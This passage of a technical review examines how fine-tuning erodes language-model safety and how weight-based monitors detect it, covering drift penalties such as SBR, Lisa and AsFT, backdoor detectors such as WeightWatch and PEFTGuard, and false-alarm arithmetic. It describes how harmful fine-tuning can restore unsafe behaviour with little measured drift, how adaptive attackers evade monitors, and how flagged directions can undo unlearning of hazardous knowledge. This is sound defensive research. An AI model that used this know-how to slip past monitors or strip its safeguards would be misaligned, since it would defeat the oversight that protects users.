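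These curves show a correlation, and anything that grows during training would correlate with falling safety. The harmless fine-tuning also used the same method that produced the danger directions, training on written answers, while the safety direction came from DPO. Some of the shared movement may therefore reflect the training method rather than harm. A direction built from harmless answers would have been a useful control.

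Wang and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence, because it used the directions to make predictions. They computed the small weight update that each training example would cause and scored the example by

sum over weight matrices of [ projection on the danger direction − projection on the safety direction ]

after scaling every update to length 1. They ranked the examples and trained separate models on five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, with one of the danger directions, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rate fell from each group to the next in ten of twelve combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

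This result somewhat overstates how well the scores predict damage. The scores depend on the weights at which the researchers compute the updates, and in three of the twelve combinations they rejected their first choice of weights because its scores did not predict damage consistently. A simpler method, in which a safety-rating model reads the examples, separated the riskiest and safest groups nearly as well, with an average gap of 43.8 percentage points compared with 49.9 for the projections.

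### Losing safety without moving far

If drift causes the loss of safety, keeping drift small should prevent it. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on drift. In one run they penalised how far the weights moved from their original values, and in another they penalised the change in internal activity across all layers. They then measured the share of unsafe answers to 1,000 new harmful requests.

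| Drift held small | Training step | Measured drift | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 60 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Weight distance | 600 | 0.88 | 73% |
| Representation change | 120 | about 35 | 12% |
| Representation change | 480 | about 35 | 59% |

Safety collapsed in both runs while the measured drift hardly changed. The weights can still change while staying at the same distance from their starting point, and many combinations of the billions of weights can produce the same harmful behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, with no penalty, moved the weights by more than 2 and changed the internal activity more than the harmful run did. An alarm threshold of 1 for weight distance would have flagged the film-review run but not the attack.

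This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, who compared runs on the same data with different training settings. Among such runs, a longer distance may well mean more damage. Lu and colleagues instead compared different kinds of data and deliberately restrained the harmful run.

They also tested whether harmful fine-tuning has to move the weights in a particular direction. They used rank-1 LoRA, in which the two matrices, A and B, are each a single list of numbers. They set A at random and trained only B. In all eight attempts, more than 65% of answers became unsafe, and the eight weight changes were almost exactly at right angles to one another. No single direction can line up closely with all eight, because its cosine with at least one must be below about 0.37.

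The eight changes look unrelated in the weights, which is a problem for any monitor that checks a fixed list of directions. This does not show that the model has eight unrelated ways to become harmful, because the changes could still affect its activity in similar ways. The cosine between two changes is the cosine between their A lists multiplied by the cosine between their B lists, and random A lists make the first factor nearly zero regardless of the training.

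### Anchoring the final layer

Lu and colleagues' proposed remedy, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the one place that every answer has to pass through. A language model scores each possible next token t as h · w_t, where h is the activity at the end of the final layer and w_t is a fixed list of numbers for that token. However the earlier layers change, the model can only produce a harmful token if h favours it. SBR therefore keeps h close to its original value on a few harmful requests, called anchors, by training with the loss

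L_task + λ · average of ‖h_θ(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖² over the anchors x′

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, h_ref is the original model's activity, and λ is 50. The main tests used eight anchors.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with 10% harmful data and 20 passes through each dataset. On average, 5.7% of answers were unsafe with SBR, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 62% with Vaccine or Booster. Average task accuracy was 78.2% with SBR and 78.1% without it. When 30% of the film-review data was harmful, 7.3% of answers were unsafe with SBR.

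The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was applied. The same penalty left 76.8% of answers unsafe at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. A single anchor was almost as effective as eight, probably because final-layer activity is similar for many harmful requests. The average squared difference from one anchor was about 2.5 for new harmful requests and 6.8 for film reviews.

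SBR itself limits representation change, so the earlier stress test shows that an average over all layers is a poor summary of such change, not that the change is uninformative. SBR also acts at roughly the point where Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models lose the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

Like other defences that act during fine-tuning, SBR only works if the provider runs the training. It also constrains the model's activity only at the end of a request, so it directly controls only the first token of the answer. An attacker might get around it with harmful requests that look like ordinary tasks, if the activity they produce is far enough from the anchors. Lu and colleagues tested one hidden attack, in which the model was trained to comply only when a trigger word followed the request. With the trigger, 4.7% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning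 with SBR, compared with 65.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Changes in weights and changes in activity

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a defence has to limit both weight changes and activity changes. A layer multiplies its input activity h by its weights W and applies a simple function f to the result. If fine-tuning changes both h and W, the layer's output changes by approximately

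f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term in the brackets is the old weights acting on changed activity, and the second is the changed weights acting on the old activity. Take single numbers, W₀ = 2 and h₀ = 3, and leave out f. The output is 6. Raising h to 4 makes it 8, raising W to 3 makes it 9, and doing both makes it 12. The formula gives 11, because it ignores the product of the two changes.

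According to this argument, limiting weight changes controls only the second term. Limiting activity changes controls the first term, but only for the prompts on which the developer measures those changes.

This derivation falls short of a proof. For a given prompt, the activity entering a layer can change only if earlier weights have changed, so a strict enough limit on every weight would control both terms. The derivation also gives only an upper bound on the change in output, and the actual change may be small even when the bound is high. Lu and colleagues' stress tests are more convincing evidence that practical limits on either quantity leave room for harm.

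The resulting method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), restricts each weight update to changes that barely affect a layer's output on a set of harmful prompts. It also penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal. The researchers found these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate components.

After harmless fine-tuning on three tasks, CWAC reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 66.0% to 9.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 64.5% to 24.2% for Mistral-7B, its weakest result. Each constraint helped on its own, but combining them worked best on all four models tested. CWAC was less effective against stronger attacks. When half the training data was harmful, 30.8% of Llama-2-7B's answers were unsafe, and at a high learning rate the figure was 68%.

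### Drift in guard models

Guard models are separate models that screen requests before they reach a chat model or an AI agent. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of three guard models on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and picked out 32 directions in each model, which they call the safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and measured how far the activity moved within this subspace. They divided this distance by the total length of the movement to get a drift ratio.

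| After harmless fine-tuning | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Drift within the safety subspace | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |
| Similarity to original structure (CKA) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Refusals before fine-tuning | 85% | 5% | 35% |
| Refusals after fine-tuning | 0% | 15% | 5% |

The movement was highly concentrated. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard have 4,096 activity directions, so a random change would have a drift ratio of only about 0.09. But the name "safety subspace" overstates the subspace's connection to safety, because only one of its 32 directions captures the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The rest mostly capture how activity varies among prompts of the same kind. Fine-tuning might concentrate its changes in the subspace without targeting safety in particular.

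The amount of drift did not predict how much safety behaviour a model lost. LlamaGuard-3 drifted almost as far as Granite Guardian but refused slightly more often afterwards, while WildGuard drifted least and lost most of its refusals. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues conclude that structural measures such as CKA work better. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among prompts before and after fine-tuning, and is 1 when the pattern is unchanged.

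Their figures only partly support this. CKA fell to zero for Granite Guardian, whose answers had become incoherent, but CKA was the same for the other two models even though their refusal rates moved in opposite directions. A separate measure of how well the activity separates harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly in WildGuard as its refusals collapsed. The refusal rates are also rough, because they come from a keyword search on 20 prompts, and 90% of the original LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying.

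A larger test on WildGuard gives clearer evidence against using drift length to predict lost safety. The researchers trained one version of the model ordinarily and another with a penalty on changes within the safety subspace. The two versions drifted almost equally far, by 17.21 and 17.17, but the attack success rate was 17.1% for the ordinary version and 3.6% for the protected one.

Drift was largest in the last layer measured. In one LlamaGuard model, it rose from about 29 in layer 20 to about 54 in layer 31. Activations usually grow in size from layer to layer, which may explain part of this rise.

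### Which measures are worth watching

Total distance is useful for comparing similar runs, such as repeated training on the same data, but it cannot distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The same goes for representation change averaged over all layers. Distance per layer shows where a model has changed, which may help an investigator, but there is little evidence that it predicts lost safety.

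A large projection of the weight change onto a danger direction is a reasonable warning sign of accidental damage to safety behaviour, if the provider calibrates the measure for each model and kind of data. A low projection doesn't prove that the model is safe, because an attacker can produce the same unsafe behaviour by changing the weights in a different direction. This limits the assurance that detectors based on weight differences can provide.

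The best-supported measure is the change in final-layer activity on harmful requests, measured just before the answer begins. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, keeping this change small preserved refusals, while keeping the broader measures small did not. But this measure is close to testing the model's answers directly, and similarly covers only the kinds of request the tester thought to include.

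## Detecting unsafe changes from the weights

To use a drift measurement, someone sets a threshold and acts on any model or request that crosses it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe changes but also raises more alarms about harmless ones. The trade-off is between the detection rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do.

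Researchers have tested weight-based detectors mostly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a request contains a secret trigger. Qi and colleagues, for example, built one into a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weights encode a backdoor even when the trigger is absent. A model that has lost its refusals altogether is easier to catch by asking it harmful questions, and there is less evidence on whether weight-based detectors would recognise such a model.

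### How WeightWatch works

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced WeightWatch, which uses the difference in weights between the base and fine-tuned models to flag suspicious requests. It requires both sets of weights, but not the fine-tuning data or examples of the backdoor.

The method relies on training leaving a concentrated mark on the weights. Suppose fine-tuning repeats a single example, which always gives a layer the same input activity v. Each step changes the layer's weight matrix by a multiple of g·vᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. After T steps, the total change is

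ΔW = −η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) · vᵀ

where η is the learning rate. However long the training lasts, this change responds to only one input pattern and pushes the output in only one direction. Real fine-tuning mixes many examples, so WeightWatch uses singular value decomposition to split the change into such pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to an input pattern vᵢ and pushes the output along a direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. The strongest pieces come first. Monitoring then goes as follows:

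1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the model's internal activity, and subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights.
2. Decompose both differences and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run normal conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between that direction and the activity at any token.
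4. Compute the same cosines for each new request, and flag it if any of them falls outside its range by more than 0.01.
5. Widen the range to include the new value.

For example, suppose the cosine with one direction stayed between −0.10 and 0.25 in all the normal conversations. A request that reaches 0.60 at any token raises an alarm. The range then extends to 0.60, so the operator has to investigate the first alarm because a second request with the same trigger may pass.

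### WeightWatch's results

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of Llama-2-7B model with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. They report that for eight of the nine, it flagged 93% to 100% of uses of the backdoor, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal conversations. For the ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, it flagged only 66.7% of backdoor uses.

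They suggest that this backdoor was harder to catch because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal conversations. Their follow-up only partly supports this explanation. After they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the share of requests flagged before the answer began rose from 27.3% to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 69.7%.

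Detection rates also depend on the quality of the backdoored models. Zhong and Raghunathan first fine-tuned all the weights on a small, inconsistent dataset, which made the models incoherent. WeightWatch flagged on average between 56% and 99% of backdoor uses in these models, depending on the type of trigger. With better data, the averages rose to between 93% and 100%.

WeightWatch was compared with a simpler detector, which measures how much a model's activity differs from the base model's, on five models with backdoors planted during training on human feedback. Both had false-alarm rates of at most 2% on normal conversations. WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered requests in every model, while the simpler detector flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the model. The simpler detector also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Safety training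 had also changed the models' activity, and the size of a change is not enough to determine which training caused it.

WeightWatch can also flag questions about topics that a model has unlearned, because unlearning is another kind of fine-tuning.

| Model | What its developers tried to remove | Queries flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Knowledge of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.7% |
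| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The weakest result is for the model with the most dangerous subject matter. The directions WeightWatch finds can also help someone undo the unlearning. When Zhong and Raghunathan cancelled the activity along flagged directions, Zephyr-RMU's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. They did no fine-tuning, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

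### How many normal conversations it needs

WeightWatch has no threshold that someone picks by hand, because the normal conversations set the ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan proved a limit on how often false alarms should occur. Suppose the monitor has recorded n − 1 normal samples for one direction, and another normal sample arrives. If all n samples come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

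2t / n

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has t = 32 × 40 = 1,280. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor needs n = 2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000 normal samples.

In practice the method needs far fewer conversations. The backdoor tests used about 45,000 to set the ranges. For that number, the formula allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5.7%, but the measured rates were between 0.2% and 0.7%. The formula adds up the risks for all the directions, so it overcounts when one conversation falls outside several ranges at once, as unusual conversations probably do. The tolerance of 0.01 also prevents some alarms.

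The WeightWatch program differs slightly from this calculation. It keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's text, and it skips the last three layers for numerical stability. It therefore does not monitor the final-layer activity that best predicted lost refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

The proof also assumes that future users resemble past ones. In one test of such a change, WeightWatch still raised few false alarms, on at most 0.4% of MMLU questions for the backdoored models and about 0.9% for the unlearned ones. A provider could see many more false alarms if its customers start using a new language or type of document.

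### Classifying adapters from their weights

WeightWatch checks requests while a model is in use. People who run a website that distributes thousands of LoRA files (adapters) would rather check each file once, before anyone downloads it. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to do this from the weights alone.

PEFTGuard introduces a collection of 13,300 adapters, some clean and some with backdoors. Adapters of different ranks have A and B matrices of different shapes, but the product BA always has the same shape for a given base model. PEFTGuard stacks these products for two attention matrices in every layer, which for Llama-2-7B makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. A small neural network takes the stack as input and outputs "clean" or "backdoored". It correctly classified 98% to 100% of new adapters when the backdoors were of types in its training data. When trained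 on only 100 adapters, it still classified 97% correctly.

It did much worse on types of backdoor it had not seen. The table shows some of these tests. The ranking score (AUC) is the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trigger in the training adapters | Trigger in the test adapters | Accuracy | Ranking score |
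|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 0.996 |
| Fixed sentence | Biblical style | 64.3% | 0.965 |
| Biblical style | Unusual grammar | 50.0% | 0.849 |
| Rare word | Fixed sentence | 50.0% | 0.670 |

In the second row, the classifier's scores separated clean adapters from backdoored ones almost perfectly, but more than a third of its decisions were wrong because the threshold set for the first type of backdoor didn't suit the second. Moving the threshold would have corrected most of the errors, but a defender needs examples of the new backdoor to know where to move it.

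Training on several types of backdoor helped. When Sun and colleagues trained on three types and combined the resulting classifiers, accuracy on the fourth was 90% to 95%. But PEFTGuard needs a new classifier for each base model with matrices of a different size. The classifier trained on ordinary LoRA was also tested on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, and ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

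*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler detector. It computes five statistics on the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer. One statistic is the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values, which is 0.8 for values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for values of 4, 3 and 3. A rule such as "when this word appears, give that answer" is simple, so learning it should produce a more concentrated change than learning a varied task.

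A logistic regression turns the 20 statistics into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then set the threshold using adapters they had kept out of training:

threshold = highest clean score + ¼ · (lowest backdoored score − highest clean score)

If the highest clean score is 0.2 and the lowest backdoored score is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3. This is closer to the clean adapters' scores, which reduces the risk of missing a backdoor but raises the risk of a false alarm. If the two groups overlap, the researchers choose the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate and a one-point fall in the detection rate, which is a poor choice when almost all adapters are clean.

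The detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three base models. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5.8% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 50 clean adapters. The clean and backdoored adapters also came from the same team and training set-up, while real uploads vary much more.

Findings differ on which statistics are useful. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of BA perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that total size was the weakest of the five statistics, with ranking scores between 0.57 and 0.61. A threshold on size may therefore work for one training recipe and fail for another.

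### Comparing a change with its purpose

A change in the weights can be large and unusual because the customer asked for it. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a way to take the purpose of the fine-tuning into account. In this setting, a company trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, with a brief describing the intended changes. The backdoor in the test made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address whenever a trigger appeared.

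A script compares the two sets of weights and writes a one-page list of the words that the change affects most. For each word, the page also gives the number of clean fine-tuned models that show the same effect. A language model then reads the page and the brief, and estimates the probability that the new model does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. An estimate above 50% raises an alarm.

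Bulut tested this on versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights in the model's layers, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. When the brief said the new address was intentional, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. The page shows some kinds of change much better than others. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 backdoors that used a different false address, but none of the 12 that altered a single character.

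The reviewer also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When Bulut instead gave it a page comparing the base and new models' answers on six example tasks, it caught 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. Even without the trigger, comparing outputs took little compute and worked at least as well as reading the weights, so a defender who can run the model should do both.

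### Calibrating against known amounts of harm

None of these detectors provides a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, or of the smallest change it can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses both problems with a test that compares a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan calls the model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, its disposition. Kaplan calibrates the test by checking that it reads zero when nothing has changed and responds correctly to changes of known size.

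For the zero check, each model answered every question twice. Across 40 versions, the two sets of answers to questions about self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two cases, which is what chance would produce.

For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows how much less often Qwen then gave the safe answer to questions about gaining resources or power for itself, compared with a version fine-tuned only on correct answers.

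| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop with step-by-step reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Drop with reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data looked the same as the one trained on correct answers, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. A provider that tests only the default setting, with reasoning on, could therefore approve a badly damaged model.

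Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of the 1.96 standard errors that keep false alarms at 5% and the further 0.84 needed to detect a true drift 80% of the time. With 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, the test could detect a drop of about 3 points in safe answers about self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on, and a drop of 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama.

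The test was much less sensitive to lost refusals. It used only 35 harmful requests and could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so detecting a 5-point change instead of a 20-point one would take 16 times as many, or 560.

Kaplan also measured internal activity along directions linked to traits such as power-seeking. These readings rose steadily with the share of harmful data, even when reasoning kept the change from showing in the answers. But fine-tuning on correct answers alone also shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and the further shift from harmful answers was about half as large. A threshold based on distance from the original model would have flagged both kinds of fine-tuning. To interpret such a reading, a provider needs to compare it with one from a second model fine-tuned in the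 same way on harmless data.

That comparison isolates the effect of harmful data, but it can miss damage that fine-tuning causes even when the data is harmless. Training on correct medical answers lowered Llama's refusal rate by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. A provider that wants to preserve refusals therefore also has to compare the new model with the original one.

### Why most alarms may be false

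Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if malicious fine-tuning is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector has a detection rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These rates are assumed, since WeightWatch's similar figures are for single requests, not whole jobs. The detector catches about 9 of the malicious jobs but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real.

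In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of jobs that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to several cases. The third row uses the rates that Bulut measured on fully fine-tuned models.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
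|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 93% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 85% | 2.2% | 9 | 220 | 4% |
| 100 | 93% | 1% | 93 | 99 | 48% |

When malicious jobs are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. Raising the detection rate from 93% to 100% in the first row would add less than one real alarm. But very low false-alarm rates are hard to demonstrate. A detector has to check about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm before its developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and none of these studies tested that many.

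A second check on the flagged jobs would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 9 real alarms and 1 false one. Two checks based on the weights are likely to share some mistakes, so testing the model's answers is a better second step.

A monitor that checks every request produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a service that receives a million requests a day would have 5,000 false alarms a day. Blocking those requests automatically may be acceptable, but nobody could investigate them all by hand.

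A high detection rate is also less useful against attackers who keep trying. If each malicious job independently has a 7% chance of passing, someone who submits ten has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. The provider has to act against the customer after an alarm, because a customer whose job is only rejected can submit another.

### Who has to control the weights

A party who controls the submitted weights can defeat checks that compare them with a reference. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch does not withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt, and Bulut did not test adaptive attackers. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against adaptive attackers. Some evaded it, though the changes that most often evaded detection usually weakened the backdoor too.

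Detection is most meaningful when the defender holds the reference checkpoint, runs the fine-tuning and serves the resulting model. A provider of hosted fine-tuning is in this position, because its customers cannot edit the weights directly or swap the model after the check. A company that fine-tunes its own model has the same control and does not face an adversary.

A website that accepts adapters from strangers controls neither the training nor the files it receives. Screening can still catch accidental damage and attackers who don't try to hide, but a clean result is weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

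## Running the two defences together

A provider could harden a model in advance and then monitor how far each customer's fine-tuning moves it. No published study appears to have compared this combination with either defence alone. The closest experiments combine hardening with a penalty on drift, which keeps the model close to a safe version but doesn't alert the provider. In the developers' own tests of these methods, models gave fewer unsafe answers with both parts than with either alone.

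### The argument for the pair

Hardening usually delays an attack without preventing it, and the delay is more useful when the weights are also monitored. A hardened model should need more training steps to become harmful, so a monitor that checks the weights at intervals has more chances to intervene. The weights should also have to move further, which would give the monitor a larger change to detect. In the two-weight example, the slower attack took 56 steps instead of 6 and moved the weights about twice as far.

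Experiments on real models partly support the claim about steps. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks during hardening made models resistant to longer real attacks. But in most of the attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran, harmfulness rose over the same part of training in hardened and undefended models, so hardening would have given a monitor little extra time.

The claim about distance is only an inference, because Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general ability but not how far the weights moved. Lu and colleagues restored harmful behaviour with less drift than harmless training causes, so a successful attack need not produce a large drift signal. Some kinds of hardening may even shrink that signal. Under the same attack, the embeddings of a model trained with Vaccine drifted less than those of an ordinary model.

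A larger signal also helps only if drift from harmless fine-tuning does not grow with it. The table gives an invented example, with drift following a bell curve, in which hardening increases the drift from an attack but makes detection worse.

| | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift, harmless fine-tuning | 3 | 7 |
| Average drift, harmful fine-tuning | 5 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of both | 1 | 2 |
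| Alarm threshold for 1% false alarms | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Attacks detected | 37% | 3% |

A proper test would run the same attacks against four set-ups: no defence, adversarial training only, drift detection only, and both. It would hold the false-alarm rate fixed and count how many harmful models reached users.

### Lisa's penalty on distance

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, proposed a method for providers of hosted fine-tuning. Training alternates between refusal examples and the customer's data, by default with 100 steps on the former and 900 on the latter. During each stage, a penalty holds the weights near the point where the previous stage ended:

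refusal stage: w̃ = the w that minimises f(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_t‖²

customer stage: w_{t+1} = the w that minimises h(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w̃‖²

Here f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on the customer's data, w_t is the result of the previous cycle, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the customer's loss is ½(w − 1)². Without the penalty, the weight would move to 1. With ρ = 1 it stops at 0.5, and with ρ = 9 it stops at 0.1. The penalty is measured from w_t, which changes every cycle, so the model can still drift a long way over many cycles.

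Huang and colleagues tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 film reviews and harmful examples. Averaged over mixtures containing 0 to 30% harmful data, 48.3% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.6% with Lisa. Alternating without the penalty gave 46.1%. Using the penalty without the refusal stages gave 32.5%, but accuracy on the film reviews fell to 87.0%, compared with 94.8% for Lisa. Most of the reduction in unsafe answers therefore came from the penalty, partly because it limited how much the model learned.

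The same research group then combined Lisa with hardening. The table shows averages over several proportions of harmful data. The Vaccine figures come from the *Lisa* paper and the Booster figures from the *Booster* paper.

| | No added defence | Hardening only | Lisa only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Lisa, film reviews: unsafe answers | 48.3% | 46.9% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| Vaccine and Lisa, film reviews: task accuracy | 95.3% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 94.0% |
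| Booster and Lisa, mathematics: unsafe answers | 27.6% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Booster and Lisa, mathematics: task accuracy | 15.6% | 18.1% | 12.0% | 13.8% |

The combinations reduced unsafe answers more than the separate results would suggest. Booster alone left 42% of the original unsafe answers and Lisa alone left 38%. If these effects multiplied, 4.3% of answers would have been unsafe with both, but the measured figure was 1.9%. For Vaccine and Lisa, the same calculation gives 38.4%, and the measured figure was 32.9%.

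Huang and colleagues also tried Booster and Lisa together on two newer models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B. With both defences, 1.1% of Gemma's answers and 1.7% of Qwen's were unsafe. Adding Lisa to Booster raised Gemma's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 58.4% to 61.1% and lowered Qwen's from 70.0% to 69.1%.

These results are the best published support for combining a defence applied before fine-tuning with one applied during it. They come from a single group, which took both its refusal and harmful examples from the same dataset, BeaverTails. They also give no evidence about alarms, because Lisa applies the same penalty to every customer.

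Other teams have had less success with Lisa. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested it on small models, with 200 harmful examples added to 2,000 film reviews. Lisa lowered the share of unsafe answers from 89.0% to 78.5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 90.0% to 77.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Task accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%, but this is little evidence that Lisa preserves learning, since labelling reviews positive or negative at random scores about 50%.

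### AsFT's limit on direction

Lisa penalises movement in every direction equally. *AsFT* penalises only movement away from a direction associated with safety training. It obtains this direction by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model, which has had no safety training, from those of the aligned version:

d = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

The fine-tuning loss is then

L_task + λ · ‖(I − C) ΔW‖², with C = d (dᵀd)⁻¹ dᵀ

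C keeps the part of the weight change ΔW that lies along d, and I − C keeps the rest, which is the only part penalised. In the paper's experiments, a model stayed safe over a longer distance along d than along directions produced by harmful fine-tuning.

In the main test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 news articles, with up to 20% of them replaced by harmful examples. Safe LoRA, one of the methods compared, projects part of the weight change onto the safety direction after fine-tuning.

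| Average over five mixtures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 21.5% | 14.5% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Task accuracy | 83.3% | 79.9% | 81.0% | 83.8% |

AsFT did less well when the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, where 14.4% of answers were unsafe, compared with 37.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

AsFT penalises only the part of an update at right angles to the safety direction, so an update straight back towards the unaligned model goes unpenalised. For example, if the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), an update of (4, −3) incurs a penalty of 25λ, while an update of (−3, −4) incurs none. Harmful fine-tuning may seldom move the model straight back, because the cosine between harmful updates and the safety direction averaged only 0.0006. But if ordinary updates are also almost entirely at right angles to the safety direction, AsFT may work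 largely as a penalty on the total distance the weights move.

### Penalties that respond to risk

A fixed penalty has to be strong enough for the worst data, so it also slows learning from good data. One common version penalises changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) writes it as

L_task + β · E[ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

where π_θ and π_ref are the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and reference models, E is an average over training inputs, and β sets the strength. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the reference model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and a harmful answer with probability 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51.

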